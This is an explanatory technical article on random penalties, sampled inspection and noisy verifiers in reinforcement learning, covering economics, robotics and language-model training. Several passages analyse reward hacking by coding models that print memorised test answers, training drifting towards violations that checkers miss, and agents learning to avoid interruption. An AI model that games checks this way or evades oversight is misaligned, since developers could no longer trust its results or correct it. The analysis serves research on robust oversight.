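# Randomised penalties and rewards in reinforcement learning

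## What a random penalty or reward is

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A random penalty or reward is a score that depends partly on chance, so the same behaviour may be penalised on one occasion and not on the next. The randomness may be deliberate, as when a developer checks only a sample of behaviour to save money, or it may come from unreliable checks. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory for fines and prison sentences long before anyone applied it to software.

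### Reinforcement learning in outline

The system under training is the agent, and its rule for choosing actions is the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop: the agent receives an observation from its environment, the policy picks an action, and the environment sends back a new observation. A reward function attaches a number to each step. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the return, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

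V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken at that step, and E is the average over all random outcomes, including the reward if it is random.

When a language model learns to write programs, the observation is a programming task and the action is the whole response. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A set of tests determines the reward, for instance 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Each response gets a single reward, so the return equals that reward.

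Training alternates between sampling responses and updating the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the update through REINFORCE, an older algorithm whose parts survive in current ones. In modern notation the change to the model's parameters θ is

Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled response more probable, and α is the step size. G is the return and b is a baseline, often the average score of comparable responses. Their difference, G − b, is the advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four programs for one task score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.5, so the first two have an advantage of 0.5 and the other two have an advantage of −0.5. The updated model then produces new responses and the cycle repeats. This training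 is on-policy because the model learns from its own current outputs.

The update uses the sampled return, not the expected return. If a penalty falls on one violation in ten, most of the violations the model samples are therefore scored as if there were no penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says the central difficulty of these methods is that the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance. A random penalty adds further variance to that estimate.

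Developers often want to prevent behaviour that the task reward does not punish. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints memorised answers may pass every test without solving anything. Such behaviour is a violation, and the honest attempt the developer wants instead is compliance. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for a violation or add a bonus for compliance. A penalty seldom works as the entire signal, because an agent can avoid it by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for violations during the task, and success fell to zero in every run that used a penalty with no reward for finishing the task.

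### Why a designer would check only sometimes

Checking a model's responses costs money even when a machine does it. In the coding stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which trained a language model on competitive programming problems, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 128 problems at every step. Running all 2,048 programs against their tests took 427.2 seconds on 384 processor cores, or up to 46 core-hours per step. The developers could hardly have skipped those tests, because they supplied the task reward, but an additional check can be limited to some of the programs. If an expert has to read each program for memorised answers, for example, a developer has good reason to send the expert only one in ten.

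Detecting violations also costs governments money. American authorities audited 1.7% of individual tax returns in 1995, and figures from the same decade put the chance of arrest for a burglary at 13.8%. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, attribute such low rates to the cost of raising them.

Graders also make mistakes. Automated checkers have replaced much costly human labelling, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that these checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. What counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. Rewarding it is an error only if the designer cares about valid reasoning.

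Finally, a penalty can be random because the harm it punishes occurs only by chance. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million in damage. The state can fine the firm $1 million for using the tank or $10 million if it ruptures, and the average fine is $1 million either way. Similarly, a program with a timing fault may crash on one run in ten. A developer who deducts points only for crashes is penalising that fault at random, even without deliberately adding any randomness.

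### Four kinds of randomness

Chance can enter at several points between a response and its score, and someone training a coding model may encounter all of them. In the simplest case, chance decides which responses are inspected. For example, after the model has written its programs, a random number generator picks one in ten for a reviewer to read. Nothing in a program affects its odds of selection.

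The amount may be random instead. Suppose the reviewer reads every program and tosses a coin to decide whether to deduct 0.4 or 2 for memorised answers. In terms of the reward signal, random inspection is a special case of this, where the amount is occasionally large and otherwise zero. But unlike random inspection, random amounts don't reduce the number of programs the reviewer has to read.

Random penalties and rewards can also come from wrong verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) produced such errors artificially. The experimenters recorded which programs passed which tests as a grid of ones and zeros, and rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. They then flipped each entry with a fixed probability. A program that passes all three of its tests scores 1, but one flip lowers its score to 2/3. In another variant, the errors affected all of a program's tests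 together. Cai and colleagues describe the general case as a noisy channel that reverses the true verdict with some fixed probability.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which result counts as positive. In papers on code checkers, a pass is the positive result, so a false positive is a bad program that passes. An inspector looking for violations counts a flag as positive, so the same error is a false negative, or missed violation.

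In the remaining kind, the chance of being flagged depends on features of the response. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports an example from another coding model, DeepCoder. The tests in DeepCoder's training data did not cover every edge case, so some incorrect programs passed all of them and later failed the official tests. The same faulty program passes every time, so "chance" here only describes how often faulty programs in general get through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that robustness studies usually model checker error as random corruption. Its experiment instead measured where the naturally occurring gaps in a test suite were, task by task, before training.

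This dependence on the response matters because it lets the agent change the odds. Under random inspection, random amounts or random errors, every violation faces the same distribution of penalties, so the policy can influence only how often it commits a violation. Once detection depends on the response, the policy can also raise its score by shifting towards violations that the checker tends to miss. Ordinary training can cause this shift, because the sampled violations that escape detection more often score higher on average, and the updates make them more common. To explain the harm that weak tests did in its experiments, *AceReason-Nemotron* similarly conjectures that the model learned to solve some problems without handling the corner cases, or by brute force that was too slow. None of this requires the model to reason about getting caught. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI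 Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentivized" in this limited sense, to mean that the training signal locally raises the probability of a behaviour.

The boundary between the kinds depends on what the policy can observe. Polinsky and Shavell mention a proposal to audit only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. Taxpayers cannot easily change their surnames, but those who know the letters know whether they can cheat safely. Likewise, a developer who inspects only the programs written for one family of tasks may consider the choice random, but a model that can distinguish the families can learn to follow the rules in the inspected family and break them in the others.

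### Trading probability against severity

The idea that a heavy penalty can replace frequent checking comes from the study of crime. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote about law enforcement in economic terms in the eighteenth century, and Bentham stated the rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of imposing it. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the subject then received little attention until Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the chance of catching offenders as something society chooses and pays for.

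In Becker's model a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The number of offences, O, depends on the probability of conviction p and the punishment f. Society wants to minimise its total loss:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

D is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment. The coefficient b is about zero for a fine, which only transfers money, and above one for imprisonment, which hurts the prisoner and costs the taxpayer money.

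If offences depend only on the product p × f, then halving the probability p and doubling the punishment f leaves the number of offences, the harm and the cost of punishment unchanged. The cost of catching people falls, so the step is worth repeating until p is close to zero and f is enormous. Becker's argument assumes that offenders are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about the average outcome. If they like risk, the loss is generally smallest at some positive p and some finite f.

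Fines are limited by what people own, but a reward signal has no such limit, and a developer can subtract a large number as easily as a small one. Becker's argument should therefore apply more strongly to a trained agent than to a human offender. Agarwal and colleagues apply it directly to a setting where one model writes programs and a second decides whether to audit them, with a cost for each audit. Polinsky and Shavell note that high sanctions may lead people to put more effort into avoiding detection, which would lower p below the level the authorities set. The same problem can arise with a coding model whose chance of being flagged depends on how it writes its code.

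### An example in numbers

Suppose an agent gains 1 from a violation and 0 from compliance. An inspector checks each response with probability 0.1, never errs, and imposes a penalty of 12 for any violation found. The expected penalty for a violation is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so compliance has the higher expected reward. The expected penalty would be the same if the inspector checked every response and imposed a penalty of 1.2, which would take ten times as many inspections, or checked one response in a hundred and imposed a penalty of 120.

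The scheme can also use a bonus instead of a penalty. The inspector still checks one response in ten, but adds 12 if the response complies and nothing if it doesn't.

| Scheme | Behaviour | Score without inspection (probability 0.9) | Score with inspection (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 12 | Violation | 1 | −11 |
| Penalty of 12 | Compliance | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 12 | Violation | 1 | 1 |
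| Bonus of 12 | Compliance | 0 | 12 |

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that for risk-neutral agents a reward and a punishment of the same size, applied with the same probability, induce the same compliance. They add that the two instruments still differ. If inspection were certain, the bonus scheme would be the penalty scheme with 12 added to every score, so compliance would earn 12 instead of 0, and violation 1 instead of −11. When the chance of inspection is one in ten, adding a constant can't turn one scheme into the other, because the violator's score depends on whether an inspection happens under the penalty, while the complier's does under the bonus.

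## Why the average decides for an ordinary learner

An agent trained to maximise expected return treats the penalty and bonus schemes in the example alike, because the only feature of a random reward that affects expected return is its mean for each state and action.

### The mean in the Bellman equation

Let R be the random reward for taking action a in state s, and let r̄(s, a) = E[R | s, a] be its mean. Under the penalty scheme, a violation has r̄ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−11) = −0.2, and compliance has r̄ = 0.

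Many algorithms work with a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They usually multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The Bellman equation splits the value into the reward now and the value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ Q(s′, a′) | s, a ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the equation becomes

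Q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) | s, a ]

Only the mean of R remains in this equation, which has exactly one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If two reward schemes have the same means and the environment otherwise behaves the same, each policy therefore has the same value under both schemes, and the same policy is best. For example, a penalty of 12 on one violation in ten, a penalty of 1.2 on every violation, and a coin toss between penalties of 0.4 and 2 on every violation all average 1.2 per violation, so they all give r̄ = −0.2.

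An algorithm doesn't know r̄ and has to estimate it from samples. Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new sample:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

When the episode ends after one response, the term with γ is zero. If α is 1/n at the nth sample, the estimate is the average of the scores so far. Suppose nine violations escape inspection and the inspector catches the tenth. The estimate is 1 after nine samples and −0.2 after ten, so violation looks better than compliance until the tenth sample.

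### The mean in the policy gradient

REINFORCE has no need to estimate Q, because it uses the sampled score directly. For a task with one response, its average update points in the direction

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × (R − b) ]

One can take this average in two stages, first over inspections with the response held fixed, and then over responses. In the first stage ∇ log π(a | s) is a constant, since it depends only on the response and the policy. With a baseline b set in advance, the only random quantity left is R, and its average is r̄(s, a):

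∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × (r̄(s, a) − b) ]

To see this in numbers, suppose a single parameter θ controls the probability q of a violation, with q = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and set b = 0. For a violation, ∇ log π is then 1 − q. A violation that escapes inspection pushes θ up by 1 − q, and one that the inspector catches pushes it down by 11 × (1 − q), both times the step size. Compliant responses score 0 and leave θ alone. The average push is

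q × (1 − q) × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11) = −0.2 × q × (1 − q)

A penalty of 1.2 applied to every violation gives the same result. At q = 0.5 the average push is −0.05, which comes from individual pushes of +0.5 and −5.5. Nine out of ten sampled violations move the policy the wrong way, but the tenth moves it back by more than the other nine combined.

In longer episodes, a penalty at step t also counts toward the returns used to score earlier actions. The two-stage average still works if, given the state and action at step t, the inspection doesn't depend on anything earlier.

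### When compliance pays

Write g for the gain from a violation, f for the penalty and p for the inspection probability. A violation scores g − p × f on average and compliance scores 0, so compliance is better when

p × f > g

With a bonus B for inspected compliance, compliance scores p × B on average and a violation scores g, so compliance scores higher when p × B > g. In the running example, the inspection probability times the penalty or bonus is 1.2 and the gain from a violation is 1, so compliance averages 0.2 more under either scheme. With an inspection probability of one in ten, any penalty above 10 is enough. With a penalty of 12, any inspection probability above 1/12, or about 8.3%, is enough. Wrong verdicts reduce the difference in both schemes.

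Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive the same conditions for people who must make an effort to comply, and let the inspection probability differ between the two schemes. A bonus of 24 for one compliant response in twenty then gives the same incentive as a penalty of 12 for one violation in ten, since both average 1.2. In their model the cost of effort varies between people, and a person complies if that cost is less than the bonus or penalty multiplied by its probability. The gain from cheating varies similarly between a coding model's tasks, because printing memorised answers gains more when an honest attempt would probably fail. With an expected penalty of 1.2, the best policy complies on tasks where cheating gains less than 1.2 and cheats on the rest.

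Delay also weakens the penalty. If it arrives k steps after the violation, the condition becomes γ^k × p × f > g. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 19 steps or more reduces the expected penalty of 1.2 to less than the gain of 1, so violation becomes the better choice.

### What the result assumes

The inspector's coin must be independent of anything the agent can observe or influence. Suppose the inspector checks one in five programs for tasks with long descriptions and none for tasks with short ones. If half the tasks are long, the overall inspection rate is still 10%. But the expected penalty is 2.4 on long tasks and zero on short ones, so compliance gives the higher expected reward only on long tasks. The Bellman equation still holds because it uses a separate mean for each state, but it is a mistake to use the overall rate in the compliance condition. Similarly, if some way of writing the violation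 halves the chance of detection, its expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain.

The objective must also be linear in the reward. Developers sometimes clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, which breaks this linearity. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the penalised score of −11 to −1 and raises the average for a violation from −0.2 to 0.8. A risk-averse objective is nonlinear by design, so the spread of the penalty matters as well as its mean.

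Finally, training has to sample enough violations for the agent to learn the average penalty. Convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but real training is finite. If each violation has a 10% chance of being inspected, the chance that 16 sampled violations all escape inspection is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

### A random penalty for a walking robot

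Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, built a random penalty into the training of Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. CaT is short for Constraints as Terminations. The robot has to follow speed commands while respecting limits on joint torque, joint speed, impact force and other quantities. At each step of the simulation, a violation carries a probability δ that the robot earns no reward from then on. The simulation itself continues and only the reward stops. The objective is

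E[ Σ_t ( Π_{k≤t} γ (1 − δ_k) ) r_t ]

This formula replaces the coin tosses with their average effect. The reward at step t counts only if no toss up to and including that step has stopped the reward. For a given sequence of states and actions, this has probability (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δ_t), so multiplying the reward by that probability gives its average over the tosses. The replacement is exact because the robot moves in the same way whether or not its reward has stopped, so a toss can't affect any later state.

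The training program therefore never tosses a coin. Chane-Sane and colleagues made two changes to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. They multiplied each reward by 1 − δ, and they replaced the flag that marks the end of an episode, normally 0 or 1, with δ. This removes the variance that real coin tosses would add. But the training program has to check every step to calculate δ, which is easy in a simulator. A developer who reads only one program in ten to save money can't use this method, because nobody knows which of the other nine contain violations.

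The termination probability depends on how serious the violation is:

δ = max over i of p_i^max × clip( c_i⁺ / c_i^max, 0, 1 )

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a moving average of the largest excess in each batch of training data, and p_i^max is the highest termination probability that limit can cause. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. For example, if the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, c_i^max is 2 and the robot applies 4 newton-metres, the ratio is 0.5. With a p_i^max of 0.25, δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step onwards.

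The constraints against knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces were hard, with p_i^max fixed at 1. All the others were soft, and their p_i^max rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The low starting value let the robot explore movements that broke a limit and learn how to recover from them.

The penalty here is the reward the robot would still have earned. Let V be the value of complying, and suppose a violation adds g to the immediate reward and leads to the same later states. Compliance is then better when

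δ × (V + g) > g

This is the earlier compliance condition, with the lost return V + g as the penalty. If the robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, V is 100. A δ of 0.05 then deters violations that gain less than about 5.3, and a δ of 0.25 deters those that gain less than about 33.

The method needs rewards that are zero or positive, because an agent expecting negative rewards would do better by ending the episode. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used ordinary terminations to train balance control for an exoskeleton, warns that an agent with negative rewards tends to end its episodes on purpose. Adding a constant to every reward solves this, but it also increases the penalty for each violation, because the agent loses the constant too when an episode terminates.

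In simulation on flat ground, CaT reached an average total reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated constrained method reached 593 and broke the limit 8% of the time, though the experimenters tested their own reproduction of it. Two stricter variants, one ending all reward at any violation and the other treating every constraint as hard, received no reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues say the likely reason is that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

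They then tested the policies on a real robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The robot got past the stairs, slope and platform in 79.4% of attempts and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the speed command as a constraint succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, with violations 1.7% of the time. These results support a graded penalty over one that is certain and total. They don't show whether real coin tosses would have trained the robot equally well, because no variant used them.

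### Later versions

Other robotics projects adopted the formula, including *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that taking the maximum over constraints instead of the sum keeps several simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming penalty, and lets engineers add a constraint without retuning the others. But only the constraint with the highest termination probability affects the return at a given step, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out, so a robot that is already breaking one limit badly gets no extra penalty for breaking another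 slightly.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, compared CaT with ordinary deductions from the reward. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, to cross rough ground, and measured how often it violated the limit it broke most. The rate was 0.50% with CaT, 1.9% with deductions proportional to the violation, and 53.4% when training enforced no limits. They tried only three sizes of deduction, with three training runs each, and only one size produced a stable gait, so better tuning might close some of the gap between CaT and deductions. Kordos and colleagues also note that CaT doesn't formally guarantee safety when the robot is operating.

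CaT gave a less favourable result on a humanoid robot. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a policy trained with CaT repeatedly drove the robot's upper-body joints past their speed limit for short periods, while a policy trained with the new method, DeCap, kept them within it. DeCap also uses termination probabilities, and its training collapsed when they rose too early.

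PPO learns only from fresh data, which takes a lot of computation to generate when the simulator has to render camera images. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) therefore moved CaT to off-policy training, which stores past experience and reuses it. The values of p_i^max and c_i^max keep changing, so a stored penalty would soon be out of date. The program therefore stores the size of each violation and recalculates δ every time it reuses the data. The real Solo-12, which stands 26 cm tall, climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of trials, jumped a 35 cm gap in 70%, and crawled under obstacles in all of them.

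Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory for the off-policy case. Let α(s, a) now stand for the probability that rewards continue, which is 1 − δ in CaT. Averaging over the coin in the Bellman equation gives

Q(s, a) = α(s, a) r(s, a) + γ α(s, a) E[ Q(s′, a′) | s, a ]

A violation therefore reduces both the current reward and the weight of all later rewards. One of the paper's two algorithms was tested on simulated human bodies that had to walk within physical limits. On a body with 90 muscles, it reached its closest match to a human gait, 62.9%, after 21 million training steps. An existing method took 90 million steps to reach its closest match, which was similar at 64.6%.

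The same analysis found that these terminations don't control the average amount of violation. In the experiments, α was exp(−λ × violation), where λ sets the strictness. The chance of surviving a total violation of G is then exp(−λG), which isn't linear in G. Suppose one policy always accumulates 1, and another accumulates 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, but with λ = 1 the steady policy survives 37% of the time and the uneven one 57%. The objective is still linear in the reward, but it favours concentrating violations in a few episodes. Milosevic and colleagues therefore recommend other methods when the designer has a fixed budget for total violations.

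### Interruptions that should not deter

Random events can deter behaviour that the designer wants. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and an operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The operator doesn't intend this as a penalty, but the robot earns nothing. Leaving aside the time spent walking, outdoor work averages 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside. In terms of the compliance condition, going outside gains 0.4 and carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1.

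Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They modelled an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour: with some probability, the agent takes an action the operator has chosen in place of its own. Whether this affects what it learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning updates an action's value with the estimate for the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Sarsa, a similar on-policy method, uses the action the agent really takes:

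Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is again the learning rate. If the operator forces a′, the low value of a′ enters Sarsa's estimate for the preceding action but does not affect Q-learning's estimate.

Their proof uses a small example with γ = 0.5. In the first state the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to a second state for a reward of 1. In the second state its best action also earns 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and always staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where no one interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa would behave like Q-learning here with one small change, which is to update with an action drawn from its own policy instead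 of the forced one.

The guarantee requires an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps exploring. The probability of interruption therefore can't be 1 from the start, though it may rise slowly towards 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studied the problem for several agents learning together.

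Random penalties can still affect Q-learning. Both update rules contain the reward R, so an operator who subtracts points at each interruption deters either kind of learner. Q-learning would also learn to avoid the rain if the program recorded the shutdown as something the environment did, because the lost reward would then count as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can be made safe to interrupt, and named policy-search methods, which include REINFORCE, as an uncertain case. Plain REINFORCE scores an action by the whole return that follows it, including whatever the agent earns or loses while someone else controls the agent.

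## Wrong verdicts

An inspector's mistakes weaken a penalty because missed violations raise the average score for violating, and penalties for compliant responses lower the average score for complying. An ordinary learner compares only these two averages, so the effect of the mistakes depends on how much they narrow the difference.

### Errors in the compliance condition

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of inspected violations that the inspector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inspected compliant responses that the inspector flags by mistake. With inspection probability p, penalty f and gain g, the average scores are

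Violation: g − p × TPR × f

Compliance: −p × FPR × f

Compliance is therefore better when

p × (TPR − FPR) × f > g

The net detection rate, J, is TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect inspector and 0 for one who flags violations and compliant responses at the same rate, for instance by tossing a coin. It is negative if the inspector flags compliant responses at a higher rate than violations.

Suppose the inspector in the running example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, so it is right nine times out of ten and J is 0.8. A violator's expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × 12 = 1.08, and a compliant agent's is 0.1 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.12. The difference of 0.96 is too small to deter a violation that gains 1. The average return is −0.08 for violating and −0.12 for complying, so the best policy is to violate.

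A penalty above 12.5 or an inspection probability above about 10.4% would restore compliance. Reducing either type of verdict error would work equally well. Raising the TPR to 0.94 or lowering the FPR to 0.06 would bring J to 0.84, which is just enough. However, only false positives penalise the compliant agent.

Errors weaken a bonus by the same amount. If the inspector adds 12 to every inspected response that looks compliant, compliance earns an average bonus of 1.08. A violation earns its gain of 1 plus an average bonus of 0.12, because it sometimes passes as compliant. The difference between the two average bonuses is again 0.96.

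Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive this result for people. They multiply the expected penalty or reward by one minus the sum of two error rates, the rate of punishing people who complied (FPR) and the rate of missing people who didn't (1 − TPR). This factor is 1 − FPR − (1 − TPR), which equals J. They credit Png (1986) with first showing that both errors reduce deterrence equally under penalties, and they cite several later papers that found the effects to differ.

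### The same factor in language-model training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same factor from the theory of language-model training and called it Youden's index, after a statistic from 1950. Their checker gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A pass is the positive result here, so the TPR is the share of good programs that pass and the FPR is the share of bad programs that pass. Reversing which result counts as positive leaves J unchanged, because the checker's TPR is one minus an inspector's FPR, and its FPR is one minus the inspector's TPR.

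Their model describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Let q be the probability that the language model writes a bad program. Good programs earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR, so good programs earn J more. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the difference in average advantage is J/σ. As in the earlier REINFORCE example, the average update to a single parameter θ carries a factor q(1 − q). Converting the change in θ into a change in q adds the same factor again. For small steps and large groups, this gives

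dq/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [q(1 − q)]²

where η is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, q falls towards 0 and the language model learns to write good programs. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, q rises towards 1. The full model divides good and bad programs into several recurring types, which adds another positive factor and leaves the direction unchanged. It does assume that the language model sometimes writes a good program to begin with, because training can't reinforce something that never appears.

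Training is faster when J is larger. Suppose half the programs are bad and the checker is right nine times in ten. The average reward is then 0.5 and σ is 0.5, so the difference in advantage is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With a perfect checker it would be 2. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, and they conclude that noise affects the speed of learning but not the eventual outcome.

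The conclusion changes when training includes a KL penalty, which developers often add to pull the policy back towards the original model. Rad and colleagues show that q then settles where this pull balances the reward. A smaller positive J puts that point closer to where training began, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

### Coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, eight programs per problem and no KL penalty. A checker ran the real tests on each program, then flipped the results at random with chosen probabilities. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first attempt.

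| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row. The experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't determine the final accuracy from runs of this length.

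In the two rows with a J of 0.3, wrongly passing bad programs did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite, with bad programs disappearing faster when the checker never rejects a good one. The formula for σ gives a better explanation. At the start, about 87% of programs are bad. If the checker passes 70% of those, rewards vary a lot and σ is about 0.44. If it instead rejects 70% of the good ones, nearly every reward is 0 and σ is about 0.19. GRPO divides by σ, so early learning should be more than twice as fast when the checker rejects good programs, although groups of only eight programs would reduce the difference.

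### When a violation has its own gain

In these experiments the checker's verdict was the whole reward. A bad program earned nothing unless the checker passed it by mistake, so g was zero and the compliance condition reduced to J > 0. When a violation brings a gain from somewhere else, the condition is

J > g / (p × f)

In the running example the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so an inspector with a J of 0.8 is below it. Under REINFORCE with a fixed baseline, the average push on θ is then +0.04 × q × (1 − q), compared with −0.2 × q × (1 − q) for a perfect inspector. The noise reverses the direction of learning even though J is far above zero, and longer training makes violations more common.

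In the earlier example of programs that print memorised answers, the gain comes from the tests and J from the reviewer. A developer who knows only that the reviewer does better than chance can't tell whether the penalty will work, because that also depends on the gain, the inspection probability and the size of the penalty. In principle, any positive J is enough if the penalty is large enough. With a J of 0.1, for example, the penalty would have to exceed 100.

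### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the reward so that its average is right. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

The denominator is J. The corrected reward averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

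The same formula corrects the penalty in the running example. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the penalty for a flagged response becomes 12 × (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 13.5, and an inspected response that the inspector doesn't flag receives a bonus of 12 × 0.1/0.8 = 1.5. The average penalty is then 0.9 × 13.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 12 for an inspected violation and 0.1 × 13.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0 for an inspected compliant response. The expected penalty for a violation, inspected or not, is 1.2 again.

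The correction makes individual rewards more variable. The variance formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) has J² in its denominator. For a correct answer, the checker's errors contribute a variance of b(1 − b)/J², which is about 0.14 if both error rates are 10% and 6 if both are 40%.

The forward correction avoids the division by leaving the reward unchanged and replacing the advantage with a fixed weight. The weight is b for an accepted answer and b − 1 for a rejected one, where b is the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. If b is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so training improves the policy by making wrong answers less likely. The method requires no error rate other than b.

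Cai and colleagues use random inspection to estimate the share of correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects. A small language model re-examines a random sample of the rejected answers, and the training program scales up the number of overturned rejections to cover all the rejected answers. For example, suppose the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the model overturns one rejection in a sample of four. That scales up to 10 wrong rejections among the 40. If the 60 accepted answers are counted as correct, the estimated rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

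Ordinary GRPO would cancel either correction. Subtracting the group's mean removes any added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scaling, so the advantages would be unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the standard deviation when they apply a correction.

The experiments used four models, trained on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected format. Averaged over six benchmarks, the forward correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected training. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 25.2% before training, 41.1% after uncorrected training and 43.1% with the correction. It scored only 29.6% when a language model replaced the rules as judge.

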